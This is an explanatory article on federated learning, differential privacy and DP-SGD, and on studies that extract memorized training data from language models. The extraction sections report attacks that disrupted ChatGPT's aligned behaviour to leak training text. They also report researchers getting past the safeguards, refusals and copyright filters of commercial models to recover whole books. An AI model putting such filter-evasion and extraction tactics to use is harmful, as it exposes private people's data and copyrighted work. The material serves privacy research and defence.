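# Can privacy-preserving training keep sensitive data out of a large model's outputs?

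## How models leak training data, and what the two techniques change

Privacy-preserving training covers methods for building a machine-learning model from sensitive records while limiting what others can later learn about the people in those records. The two best-known methods are federated learning and differential privacy (DP). In federated learning, participants keep their data and send only model updates to a coordinator. DP mathematically limits how much one unit of data can change what a training process produces. Both are relevant to large language models, which outsiders can prompt into reproducing passages of their training text.

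Suppose a hospital trains a language model on ten years of clinical notes, which contain names, diagnoses, medications and remarks about patients' families. Its doctors use the model to summarise records and draft letters, and the hospital later opens it to outside clinics through a web service. Clinic staff never see the notes, but they can give the model any prompt and read its response.

The notes can leak from this arrangement at three points. The first is the central data store where the hospital gathers the notes for training. A thief or a careless administrator can expose them there without touching the model. The second is the updates that hospitals send to a coordinator when several of them train a model together. These updates can carry traces of the notes. The third is the finished model, which can leak the notes through its answers or, if the hospital publishes it or installs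 it on the clinics' own machines, through its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training.

In *How to DP-fy ML*, Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) divide the same path into six levels of access: the raw data, the training set, one user's updates, intermediate models or summed updates, the final weights, and predictions. For the first four, they argue, ordinary security can often provide most of the protection, because an organisation can restrict access to a few trusted engineers. The weights and predictions are harder to guard, since the intended use of the model may expose them.

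### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

Memorization happens when a model stores details specific to particular training records, beyond what it learns from the data in general. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). After training on a million notes, the hospital's model will give a high probability to "the patient denies chest pain", as would any competent medical model, because doctors often write that phrase. If it also gives a high probability to one patient's name followed by that patient's rare diagnosis and street address, it has probably memorized the patient's notes.

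To tell the two cases apart, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose scoring the suspect text by how readily the model generates it, then scoring similar texts that the model cannot have seen, such as notes written after training ended. The suspect text counts as memorized only if its score exceeds a threshold based on the unseen texts' scores. A test that flags a note only when it outscores all of 999 comparable unseen notes will raise a false alarm for at most one unseen note in 1,000. The comparison also handles prompts that include a passage for the model to repeat. A capable model will copy seen and unseen passages equally well, so its success is no evidence of memorization.

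Extraction means recovering training text by querying a model or inspecting its weights. Some researchers, including Cooper and colleagues, use the word only for text obtained by prompting. The usual test is to give the model the opening of a training document and check whether it continues with the exact words that followed. An attacker at one of the clinics might type the standard header of a discharge letter, add a patient's name, and read the diagnosis in the model's reply.

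A model can memorize a passage that nobody manages to extract, because the probability of generating a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives each of 50 tokens a 99% chance, it produces the passage in about 60% of attempts. At 90% per token, it produces the passage in roughly one attempt in 200, which may still be vastly more often than a model that was not trained on the passage would. A failed extraction attempt therefore does not show that a record was absent from the training data or that the model has memorized none of it.

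In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to determine whether it was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, studied attackers who can query the model but not look inside it. They trained a second model to distinguish the target model's predictions on its training records from its predictions on other records.

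Confirming that a record was in the training set can be damaging even though the attacker already has the record. *Balancing Transparency and Risk* (2023), an overview of the dangers of publishing model weights, gives the example of a hospital that trains a cancer-prediction model on its patients' data. An attacker who confirms that a person's record was used learns that the person was a patient there and has or had cancer. Such attacks are easier with access to the weights than through a web service alone.

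Researchers often grade these attacks by attack AUC, which measures how well an attack separates training records ("members") from others. The attack gives every record a score, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. If two members score 0.9 and 0.4 and two non-members score 0.6 and 0.2, the member scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

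The AUC is an average, so it can hide serious harm to a few people. If an attack identifies ten of 1,000 members with certainty and guesses about the other 990, its AUC is 0.505, which looks harmless even though ten patients have lost their privacy. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore argue for measuring the share of members that an attack catches while wrongly flagging very few non-members, for instance 0.1% or less.

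### Federated learning and secure aggregation

Federated learning attacks the problem at the data store, by not having one. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term for training on mobile phones, where the raw material is what people type and photograph. The same procedure works for hospitals. It runs in rounds:

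1. The coordinator picks some or all of the participants and sends them the current model.
2. Each participant trains its copy on its own data, often for several passes.
3. Each participant sends the resulting model, or the change from the version it received, back to the coordinator.
4. The coordinator averages what it receives, giving more weight to participants with more data, and begins the next round with the average.

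This is federated averaging. If participant $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ training examples and returns weights $w^k_{t+1}$, the new model is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}.$$

If three hospitals hold 60,000, 30,000 and 10,000 notes, and local training leaves one weight at 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 respectively, its new value is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.43. The local passes reduce communication. Participants could instead return a single gradient per round (the direction in which each weight should move to reduce the model's error), but training would then need far more rounds, and on phones the upload is the bottleneck.

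No note leaves its hospital, but McMahan and colleagues were clear that participants must still place some trust in the server. The updates they send can reveal words from the training text. Many language models have weights that belong to individual words, and the gradient for such a weight is non-zero only if the word occurred in that text. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) point out in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* that anyone who can inspect one user's update to a keyboard model can therefore tell which words that user typed. A hospital's update might reveal the name of a rare disease.

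To average the participants' updates, the coordinator needs only their sum. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the coordinator see only that sum. In its simplest form, each pair of participants agrees on a random number, or mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold the values 5, 7 and 9, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. A and B share the mask 31, A and C share 62, and B and C share 18. A sends 5 + 31 + 62 = 98. B sends 7 − 31 + 18 = −6, which wraps to 94. C sends 9 − 62 − 18 = −71, which wraps to 29. Each message on its own looks like a random number, but 98 + 94 + 29 = 221, which wraps to 21, the sum of 5, 7 and 9.

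When a participant loses its connection, the masks it shared with others no longer cancel. Bonawitz and colleagues solve this by having each participant split the secrets behind its masks into pieces and distribute them, so that a large enough group of the others can rebuild the masks if it drops out. A dishonest server could then claim that C dropped out, collect the pieces and unmask an update that C did send. To prevent this, each participant adds a further mask of its own, and the others release pieces for only one of the two kinds of mask for any one participant. More than half of the participants must finish the protocol if the server only snoops, and the threshold rises to two thirds if the server may lie about who has left.

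The server still sees the total, so in the keyboard example it learns that somebody in the group typed the word, but not who. A sum over ten thousand phones hides each contributor much better than a sum over three hospitals does. Neither federated averaging nor secure aggregation changes what the finished model can memorize, because the average still comes from every participant's notes.

### Differential privacy

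Differential privacy works on that remaining problem. It is a property of a process, here a training run, and the process has to involve chance: run it twice on the same data and it produces two somewhat different models. Let $D$ be a dataset and $D'$ the same dataset with one record added or removed. For any set $S$ of possible results, write $p_S(D)$ for the probability that training on $D$ gives a result in $S$. The training process satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets and every $S$,

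$$p_S(D) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, p_S(D') + \delta.$$

In words, one record can raise the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus $\delta$. The formula also holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped, so the same bound limits how much one record can lower that probability.

Suppose $S$ is the set of models that mention a rare blood disease when someone asks about a certain patient, and that training without the patient's only note yields such a model 1% of the time. If δ is negligible, training with the note can raise this to at most 1.1% when ε (epsilon) is 0.1, and 2.7% when ε is 1. When ε is 10, the multiplier on the original probability is about 22,000, so the formula permits almost any probability. Ponomareva and colleagues class ε of 1 or less as a strong guarantee, and 10 or less as a reasonable and widely used goal for machine learning. They write that above 10,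 the guarantee alone is not sufficient evidence of anonymity. Because the multiplier at 10 is so large, the case for that goal must also rest on experience with attacks and deployments.

δ (delta) is an allowance for failure. On the most pessimistic reading, each record faces a probability δ of outright exposure, so a dataset of $n$ records can expect δ × $n$ such accidents. A hospital with a million notes that settled for δ = 0.00001 would be accepting ten. The standard advice is accordingly to keep δ far below 1/$n$. The noise that DP training normally uses does not in fact fail in this all-or-nothing way; its guarantee loosens by degrees.

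The definition implies that anything computed from the output of a differentially private process, without going back to the data, carries the same guarantee. If a public model's training run satisfies DP, so do its final weights and every answer it gives about its training data, however many questions the clinics ask.

### One step of DP-SGD

Neural networks normally learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, the computer draws a batch of examples, computes the average gradient over the batch, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. DP-SGD, the standard way to train with DP, changes how the computer calculates that average. Later work has built on the version in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016).

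The computer first calculates a separate gradient for every example $x_i$ in the batch:

$$g_i = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; x_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\ell$ for the error on that example. Ordinary training can skip this and go straight to the batch average, which is why DP-SGD tends to be slower.

Next comes clipping. The trainer fixes a maximum length $C$, and the computer shrinks any longer gradient to that length without changing its direction:

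$$\bar g_i = g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right).$$

With $C = 1$, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, is scaled down to (0.6, 0.8). A gradient shorter than 1 does not change. Even an unusual patient note can therefore change the batch's gradient total by at most $C$.

The computer then adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to the sum, and divides by the batch size $B$:

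$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

The noise multiplier σ sets the noise in proportion to $C$, the largest contribution any single example can make. If σ is 4 and $C$ is 1, the noise on each coordinate of the sum has a standard deviation of 4, four times the most that one note could have added. The noise does not grow with the batch, so dividing the sum by a batch size of 1,000 notes reduces the standard deviation to 0.004, while averaging preserves what the notes have in common. The weights then move by the learning rate η times this noisy average: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\tilde g$.

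Each training step leaks a little information about the data. A procedure that Abadi and colleagues call the privacy accountant adds up this loss over the whole run and calculates a final ε for a chosen δ. Choosing batches at random reduces the loss, since a note that enters only 1% of the batches has no direct effect on the other 99%. With that sampling rate, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 0.00001, an older theorem for combining steps gives an ε of 9.34, while their accounting method gives 1.26. The noise is the same in both calculations, so the smaller figure comes entirely from a tighter proof. Under their bound, ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so a run four times as long has about twice the ε.

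The calculation assumes that each example enters each batch by an independent random draw, but training software commonly shuffles the data and works through it in order. Sinha and McKenna (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that Google's team first loaded data in uniform batches while preparing a one-billion-parameter language model, then switched to independent random sampling to get the best guarantee for the least noise.

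### What one guarantee covers

DP is defined in terms of adding or removing "one record", and the person who sets up the training decides what counts as one. This privacy unit can be a text sequence, a record, a patient, a user or an institution, so two models with the same ε can protect very different things.

Google's team trained VaultGemma with a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 consecutive tokens. The team split long documents into several sequences and packed short documents together into one. If a fact occurs in a single sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never trained on that sequence. If many sequences contain the fact, the model may well be able to supply it. Sinha and McKenna add that protecting whole users would be better where the data map clearly onto people.

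A patient with a chronic illness may have forty hospital notes that each repeat the diagnosis, so a guarantee for single notes protects that patient much less than its ε suggests. Under this weakening, called group privacy, a guarantee of ε for one note becomes a guarantee of $k$ε for someone with $k$ notes, with a larger δ as well. Making the patient the unit from the start fixes this, because the training process then bounds the combined influence of all of a patient's notes. The rule for comparing datasets also needs checking. Some authors let one record be replaced by a different one, whereas the definition above only adds or removes a record, and Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that the replacement version is about twice as strong at the same ε.

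### Combining the techniques

Who adds the noise also matters. A hospital training on its own notes can run DP-SGD on its own computers, and the guarantee then covers what it releases. Hospitals that do not trust a common coordinator could each add enough noise to hide their own update, but that much noise usually damages the model badly. Distributed DP is a compromise in which each of $n$ participants adds only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of that noise, or a hundredth of it in a group of ten thousand. Secure aggregation then lets the coordinator see only the sum of the updates, which contains the full amount of noise.

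An official at NIST, the US standards institute, has called differential privacy "the best method we know of" against attacks on a model after training, but cautioned that it does not stop every type of attack. Differential privacy does not prevent someone from stealing the notes from a server.

| Technique | Central data store | Updates sent during training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning alone | Removes it; data stay at each site | Creates this exposure | Sets no limit on memorization |
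| Federated learning with secure aggregation | Removes it | Hides each site's update; the total stays visible | Sets no limit on memorization |
| DP-SGD run by one trusted trainer | No protection; the trainer holds the data | No updates pass between sites | Limits the influence of each privacy unit |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation and distributed DP | Removes it | Shows the coordinator only a noisy total | Limits the influence of each privacy unit |

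## Extraction studies on language models trained without formal protection

Training with differential privacy takes longer and tends to make a model less accurate, so the developers of GPT-2, GPT-3 and most other well-known language models did not use it. Extraction studies on such models measure how much training text outsiders can recover, and which kinds, when no formal guarantee limits what a model stores. The kind of text matters to, for example, a hospital deciding whether its notes need protection.

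### GPT-2

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, had memorized hundreds of passages from its training text. Before then, many researchers expected large language models to leak very little, because a model that has memorized its training text usually predicts that text much better than new text. GPT-2's error on training text was only about 10% lower than on other text, but this was an average, and it could stay small even though the model had memorized some passages.

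The attack on GPT-2 needed only the text the model produced and the probabilities it assigned. The researchers generated 200,000 passages in each of three ways, one of which started from short snippets of web pages. They then ranked the passages by six scores, most of which compared GPT-2's probability for a passage with a separate measure of how predictable it was, such as a smaller model's probability or the passage's size after file compression. A phrase repeated many times is probable but also compresses well, so it ranks low. A long random code with a high probability ranks near the top, because GPT-2 would be unlikely to predict it unless it had trained on it.

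The researchers selected 1,800 candidates from the 18 combinations of method and score, searched for them on the web and asked OpenAI to check them against the training data. GPT-2 had memorized 604 of them. In the best combination, 67 of 100 candidates were training text.

Much of the text extracted from GPT-2 was news, log files, licences and other public boilerplate. But 46 of the passages named individuals outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, 16 of them for private people. One gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. GPT-2 also mixed records together. In one output, it described a real murder from 2013 and attributed it to someone who died in a nightclub shooting three years later.

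All of GPT-2's training text came from the public web, so the study exposed no secrets. It did recover some text that website owners had since taken down.

### Model size, prompt length and repetition

The 604 passages are only a minimum, because the researchers could check so few candidates. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured memorization more directly, using the GPT-Neo models, which range from 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte collection. They prompted each model with the openings of training passages and counted a passage as memorized only if the model produced the exact next 50 tokens.

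Extraction succeeded more often with larger models, longer prompts and passages that occurred more often in the training set. On a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated passages, a tenfold increase in model size raised the success rate by 19 percentage points. The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of the sample from 50-token prompts and 65% from 450-token prompts.

Larger models are also better at predicting text they haven't memorized, so as a control the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Most of the difference must come from memorization. The rates were much lower on a random sample, where few passages repeat often, and the researchers estimated that the largest model had memorized at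 least 1% of the Pile.

*A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) also found that memorization grew with model size and prompt length in the Pythia models, a research family of 70 million to 12 billion parameters. But a larger model does not always memorize more than a smaller one from another family. In the 2022 experiments, the 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorized a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. OPT's developers had trained it on a somewhat different mix of text and had removed duplicates first, and the researchers could not tell which of these explained the gap.

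Repetition matters most for privacy because it largely determines which passages the model outputs, while model size and prompt length raise the risk for all the training text. Each training step on a passage adjusts the weights to make its exact tokens slightly more probable. The phrase "the patient denies chest pain" becomes more probable with every note that contains it, while a phone number found in only one note becomes more probable only when that note comes up. Small increases in each token's probability also compound over the length of a passage.

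The GPT-2 study also tested the effect of repetition on a single kind of text. One web page in the training set contained addresses of Reddit discussions, some of them repeated hundreds of times. The largest version of GPT-2 reproduced every address that occurred 33 times or more. It reproduced none of the three rarer addresses reported in the study, which occurred 8 or 17 times. The medium version reproduced about half of the addresses, and the smallest version reproduced none without extra help.

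Training on the same data several times has a similar effect to repeating text within the dataset. OpenAI trained GPT-2 for about 12 passes over its data, so an address that occurred 33 times in the data appeared nearly 400 times during training. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that models trained for more passes on the same text leaked more of it. Developers have a commercial reason to make extra passes, because a small model trained for longer can match a larger one and costs less to run.

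### Personal data and commercial chatbots

An attacker usually doesn't know how the passage they want begins. Nasr and colleagues therefore took nine models with public training data, prompted them with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, and generated a billion tokens from each. Each model's output contained between about 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct 50-token sequences that exactly matched its training data. In a longer run on the largest GPT-Neo model, this method recovered about 35% of the passages that the 2022 method had identified as memorized.

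ChatGPT looked much safer at first. Its developers train it to hold a conversation and refuse some requests, a process called alignment. Under ordinary prompting, only 0.02% of the tokens from its underlying model, gpt-3.5-turbo, came from passages copied from the web. The researchers then found inputs that disrupted its aligned behaviour and raised the rate about 150-fold. For $200 in fees, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct training passages, the longest over 4,000 characters.

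OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training set, so the researchers matched its outputs against nine terabytes of web text that other developers use for training. This method misses memorized text that isn't in the collection. When they checked 494 outputs by hand with a search engine, they found 150 memorized passages, while the automatic comparison had found 70.

The researchers also searched 15,000 ChatGPT outputs for personal data, such as phone numbers, email and postal addresses, and names with birthdays, and checked what they found against the web text. They found memorized personal information in 16.9% of the outputs. When an output appeared to contain personal details, they were real 85.8% of the time. These outputs came from an attack, and an ordinary user would see such details far less often.

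A routine privacy test would have missed nearly all of this memorized text. The researchers prompted ChatGPT with all but the last 50 tokens of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered. ChatGPT supplied the exact ending for 3.5% of them, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a sibling model with less conversational training, did so for 75%. Alignment had changed how ChatGPT responded to prompts but had left the memorized text in its weights. A hospital that ran only this test on such a chatbot would wrongly conclude that the model had memorized very little.

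The 2023 attack worked on none of the other commercial models the team tried. The later version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), describes two attacks that undo alignment. The team used them to recover thousands of training examples from commercial models, including ChatGPT.

### Whole books from four production models

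Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether commercial systems could output much longer works. In August and September 2025 they tried thirteen books, eleven of them under US copyright, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They gave the model only a short piece of a book's opening, usually a sentence or two, and then repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied from the start, but the researchers first had to get past the safeguards on the other two.

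They counted a stretch of output only if at least 100 words matched the book almost word for word and in order. The share recovered is the total length of these stretches divided by the length of the book. The table shows that share for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and the longest matching stretch for four of the books.

| Model | Share of *Harry Potter* recovered | Longest stretch, *Harry Potter* (words) | *Frankenstein* | *The Hobbit* | *A Game of Thrones* |
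|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 8,732 | 8,835 | 1,091 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 448 | 571 | 138 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 275 | 1,816 | 836 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 474 | 205 | 0 |

The researchers recovered more than 94% of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet: *Harry Potter*, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other runs across all four models produced 10% of the book or less, but even the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok 3 came to about 3,700 words. The *Harry Potter* run cost about $120 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $2.44 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

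These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers tuned the settings separately for each one and mostly report the single run that recovered the most. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals, so the 4.0% is a minimum for what GPT-4.1 had memorized.

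As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. None of the models could continue its opening, which supports memorization as the explanation for the other results. All four also failed on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel that is far less famous than the rest, even though it is in Books3, a collection that some developers have used for training. For the other books, the researchers mostly chose titles that an earlier study had found heavily memorized by Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. The results therefore show how much text can be extracted from a production model in favourable cases, but provide little evidence about a typical book.

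### Near misses and membership inference

Exact matching overlooks passages that a model almost reproduces. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, tested how well the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model predicted the last ten tokens of each of 7,000 training passages from seven sources. At each position, they gave the model the true text up to that point and checked whether it ranked the true next token first.

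The model ranked all ten tokens of the ending first in 10.5% of the passages, and missed one or two in another 18.7%. Code accounts for much of the 10.5%, since the rate was 44.2% for code from GitHub and 1.3% for biomedical articles. Ordinary extraction goes wrong at the first missed token, because the model then continues from the wrong word.

Chen and Shokri tried to correct such errors by comparing the model's probabilities with those of a Pythia model about a hundredth of its size. Smaller models memorize less, so a token that the large model favours much more strongly than the small one is more likely to come from the training text. This method recovered about 9% of the passages with one error and 0.2% of those with two. Passages with one error made up only 8.2% of the total, so adding the method to ordinary extraction would raise the share recovered from 10.5% to a little over 11%.

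The paper classes the other 89.5% of passages as partly memorized, which is too broad. Chen and Shokri did not run the same test on passages the model had not seen in training, the comparison that Cooper and colleagues call for, so the model may have guessed an unknown share of the near misses without having memorized them.

Their correction method is a form of membership inference, applied to one token at a time. Membership inference is hard on large language models. The strongest attacks train many copies of a model, some with the record in question and some without it, which takes too much computation at this scale. Attacks that need less computation use the target model's probabilities, but a model trained on a huge dataset assigns similar probabilities to the average training passage and the average new one.

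In the GPT-2 study, the researchers first picked 100 passages mainly for their high probability under the model, and only 9 were memorized. When they picked passages by comparing that probability with the text's compressed size, 59 of 100 were memorized. The comparison works best on heavily memorized records, which are the ones extraction puts at risk.

### What deduplication and output filters remove

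Repetition drives memorization, so developers can delete repeated text before training, a step known as deduplication. Carlini and colleagues' 2022 paper compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on the same web text with and without deduplication. Among passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data, the model trained without deduplication memorized 3.6%, while the model trained after removing repeated 50-token strings memorized 1.2%. Deduplication did not help with passages that occurred more than about 100 times. The researchers suspect that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text misses some near-copies.

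Coarser deduplication reduces extraction less. Nasr and colleagues compared Pythia models with versions trained on deduplicated data. The estimated number of extractable passages was 5% lower for the deduplicated 1.4-billion-parameter model and unchanged for the 6.9-billion-parameter one. OpenAI had also removed duplicate documents from GPT-2's training set, but this did not remove repetition within a single page, such as the list of Reddit addresses.

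This problem is harder with medical records. Software that deletes matching text will catch a letter filed twice but miss forty notes, written by different doctors in different words, that all give the same patient's name and rare disease. Deleting the repeated facts as well would remove information the model may need to learn medicine.

An output filter checks what a model produces before the user sees it. Filters and refusals stop some leaks. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, Google's filter against reciting copyrighted text interrupted early runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4.1's refusals ended most of its runs. But the researchers found ways to continue with Gemini and extracted 76.8% of *Harry Potter*. Filtering leaves the memorized text in the weights, and if a developer publishes them, anyone can run the model without the filter.

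A filter also has to recognise what it should block. For a famous novel, a company can store the text and compare the model's outputs with it. A hospital that did the same would have to keep a searchable copy of its patient notes next to a service open to outsiders. Even then, a filter that looks for matching text would miss a paraphrase, and one that looks for phone numbers and addresses would miss a description of the only person in a village with a particular disease.

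Another safeguard is to limit how many token probabilities a service returns with its answers. Some commercial services reveal only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. In Chen and Shokri's tests, when the model's first choice was wrong, the true token was among the top 20 in 72% to 82% of cases, depending on the source of the text. Returning fewer tokens would leave an attacker able to correct fewer of these errors, but it would not stop a model from reproducing passages it has memorized exactly.

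### Text that occurs only once

The training sets of commercial models may contain thousands of copies and quotations of *Harry Potter* from the web, whereas a patient's discharge letter may occur only once in a hospital's data. The book experiments therefore cannot show how likely a model is to reproduce such a letter. The personal details extracted from ChatGPT do not show this either, because Nasr and colleagues did not report how often each one occurred in the training data, and contact details often appear on several web pages.

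The direct evidence on text that appears only once in the training data is fairly reassuring for small models. Carlini and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the models they studied rarely memorized text inserted once. The largest model in their main experiments had 6 billion parameters. They thought the leading models of the time, which had more than 200 times as many parameters, had probably memorized many passages repeated only a few times.

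The GPT-2 study is consistent with this, even though it emphasizes that strings found in just one training document could be extracted. The paper lists nine random strings of this kind, and each occurred between 10 and 311 times within its document. With 12 passes over the data, even the rarest came up about 120 times during training.

The wording of a letter in a medical record may be unique, but the patient's name, address and main diagnosis recur in note after note. Across forty notes, these details would appear more often than the 33 times at which GPT-2 reproduced web addresses, although that threshold comes from one model and one kind of text. A hospital is also likely to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on the hospital's own notes, and if the dataset is small, training may repeat each note many times.

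Before a hospital relies on memorization being rare, it also needs to know the rate. If a model memorized one in 10,000 of the notes that occur only once, a hospital with a million such notes would have 100 exposed. To measure a rate that low, researchers need to know exactly how often each record occurred in the training data, which companies do not disclose for their commercial models. Researchers can instead plant artificial records, known as canaries, in the training data a chosen number of times and test whether the trained model reproduces them.

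## What the mathematics of differential privacy guarantees

Extraction studies show what particular attackers got out of particular models, so a better attack can overturn a reassuring result, as the 2023 attack on ChatGPT did. Differential privacy limits every attack, including those not yet invented. Its two numbers, ε and δ, are hard to interpret, but a few lines of algebra turn them into an upper limit on how likely a stranger is to learn something from a patient's notes, which is what the patient would rather know.

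### The bound on guessing a secret

Suppose a patient's note contains the four-digit code that visiting nurses use to open the key box outside her house, and no other note contains it. An attacker examines the trained model in any way they like, then makes one guess at the code. Let κ (kappa) be the best chance of guessing correctly without the model. If the patient picked the code at random, κ is 1 in 10,000.

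If the hospital trains the model without this note, nothing in the model depends on the code, so the attacker is right with probability at most κ, however cleverly they question the model.

Now the hospital trains with the note. For each possible code $z$, some set of models $S_z$ would lead the attacker to name $z$. Let $q_z$ be the probability that training without the note produces a model in that set. By the definition of DP, adding a note that contains $z$ can raise this probability to at most $e^{\varepsilon} q_z + \delta$. Averaged over all 10,000 codes, $q_z$ is the attacker's success rate without the note, which is at most κ. The success rate with the note, $s$, therefore satisfies

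$$s \le e^{\varepsilon}\kappa + \delta.$$

If the secret is easy to guess, the right-hand side exceeds 1 and the formula is useless. A second ceiling comes from the attacker's failures. Without the note, the attacker fails with probability at least 1 − κ. Removing the note can multiply the probability of failure by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from the small δ, so the attacker must already fail at least $e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\kappa)$ of the time when the note is there. This gives

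$$s \le 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\kappa) + \delta,$$

and whichever ceiling is lower applies.

At ε = 2, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 7.4. With a negligible δ, the chance of guessing the key-box code rises from 1 in 10,000 to at most about 7 in 10,000. If a million patients had such codes and an attacker guessed once for each, the attacker would expect to get 100 right without the model and at most about 740 with it. With three guesses per patient, the chance of guessing a given patient's code is κ = 3 in 10,000 without the model and at most about 22 in 10,000 with it.

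For a yes/no diagnosis with even odds, however, the first formula gives 3.7, which is no limit on a probability, and the second gives 1 − 0.135 × 0.5, or 93%. Training with the same ε can therefore protect a door code well but a diagnosis hardly at all. *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks with Rényi Differential Privacy* (2022) uses a different method and also finds that the secrets most at risk are those that were likeliest to begin with, and that a secret's length helps protect it.

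The 93% ceiling also depends on the rule for comparing datasets. Under the add-or-remove rule, changing a note's diagnosis from positive to negative takes two steps, because the original note must be removed and the changed one added. Under the replacement rule it takes one step, and the ceiling at ε = 2 falls to 88%.

### What the attacker already knows

The proof compares two training runs that share all the other notes, so anything those notes reveal counts towards κ. The model may learn from other patients' notes that doctors prescribe a certain drug only for HIV. An attacker who knows that a man takes the drug can then use the model to infer his diagnosis, even if it never trained on his notes. Differential privacy does not limit this kind of inference, and could not do so without preventing the model from learning medicine.

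The ceiling is meaningful only if the baseline κ is realistic. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) describes two attackers who want to learn a patient's HIV status from a release of medical data. A "marketer" targets nobody in particular and can only guess from how common HIV is in the population, while a "journalist" has looked up the patient's demographics. If κ is 0.4% for the marketer and 20% for the journalist, the ceilings at ε = 2 are about 3% and 89%. A hospital that wants its release to look safe has a reason to quote the marketer's ceiling, and Kulynych and colleagues warn that an unrealistically low baseline would make privacy claims misleading.

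A single bound covers three risks for which earlier work had separate and inconsistent formulas: re-identification (picking out the one record that belongs to a person), attribute inference (guessing a detail such as a diagnosis) and reconstruction (recovering part or all of a record). The bound uses a curve instead of a single pair of ε and δ. For each false-alarm rate, the curve gives the best hit rate that any membership-inference attack on the training process could achieve. If an attacker could guess a secret with probability κ without the model, their chance of guessing it with the model is at most the best membership-inference attack's hit rate at a false-alarm rate of κ.

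The curve matters because any amount of noise satisfies many (ε, δ) pairs at once, with a smaller ε paired with a larger δ. Ceilings calculated from a single published pair ignore the others and come out too high. The US Census Bureau released state-level data from the 2020 census with ε = 10.6 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Under the standard conversion, the release could raise an attacker's chance of guessing a personal detail by more than 99 percentage points. For the same noise, a more careful method lowers that ceiling to 73 points, and Kulynych and colleagues' later bound lowers it to 52, which is the worst case over all values of κ.

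A tighter calculation also lets a developer add less noise for the same protection. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned small GPT-2 models to classify the sentiment of sentences, limiting the rise in an attacker's chance of reconstruction to 15 percentage points. Accuracy was 52% when they set the noise with the earlier method and 70% with their own.

### How hard a secret must be to guess

Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) show in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that no proof can lower these ceilings for every training process. They construct a release procedure that satisfies the DP guarantee and lets an attacker succeed exactly as often as the ceiling allows. Proving a lower ceiling therefore requires facts about the particular training process, such as the curve that Kulynych and colleagues use.

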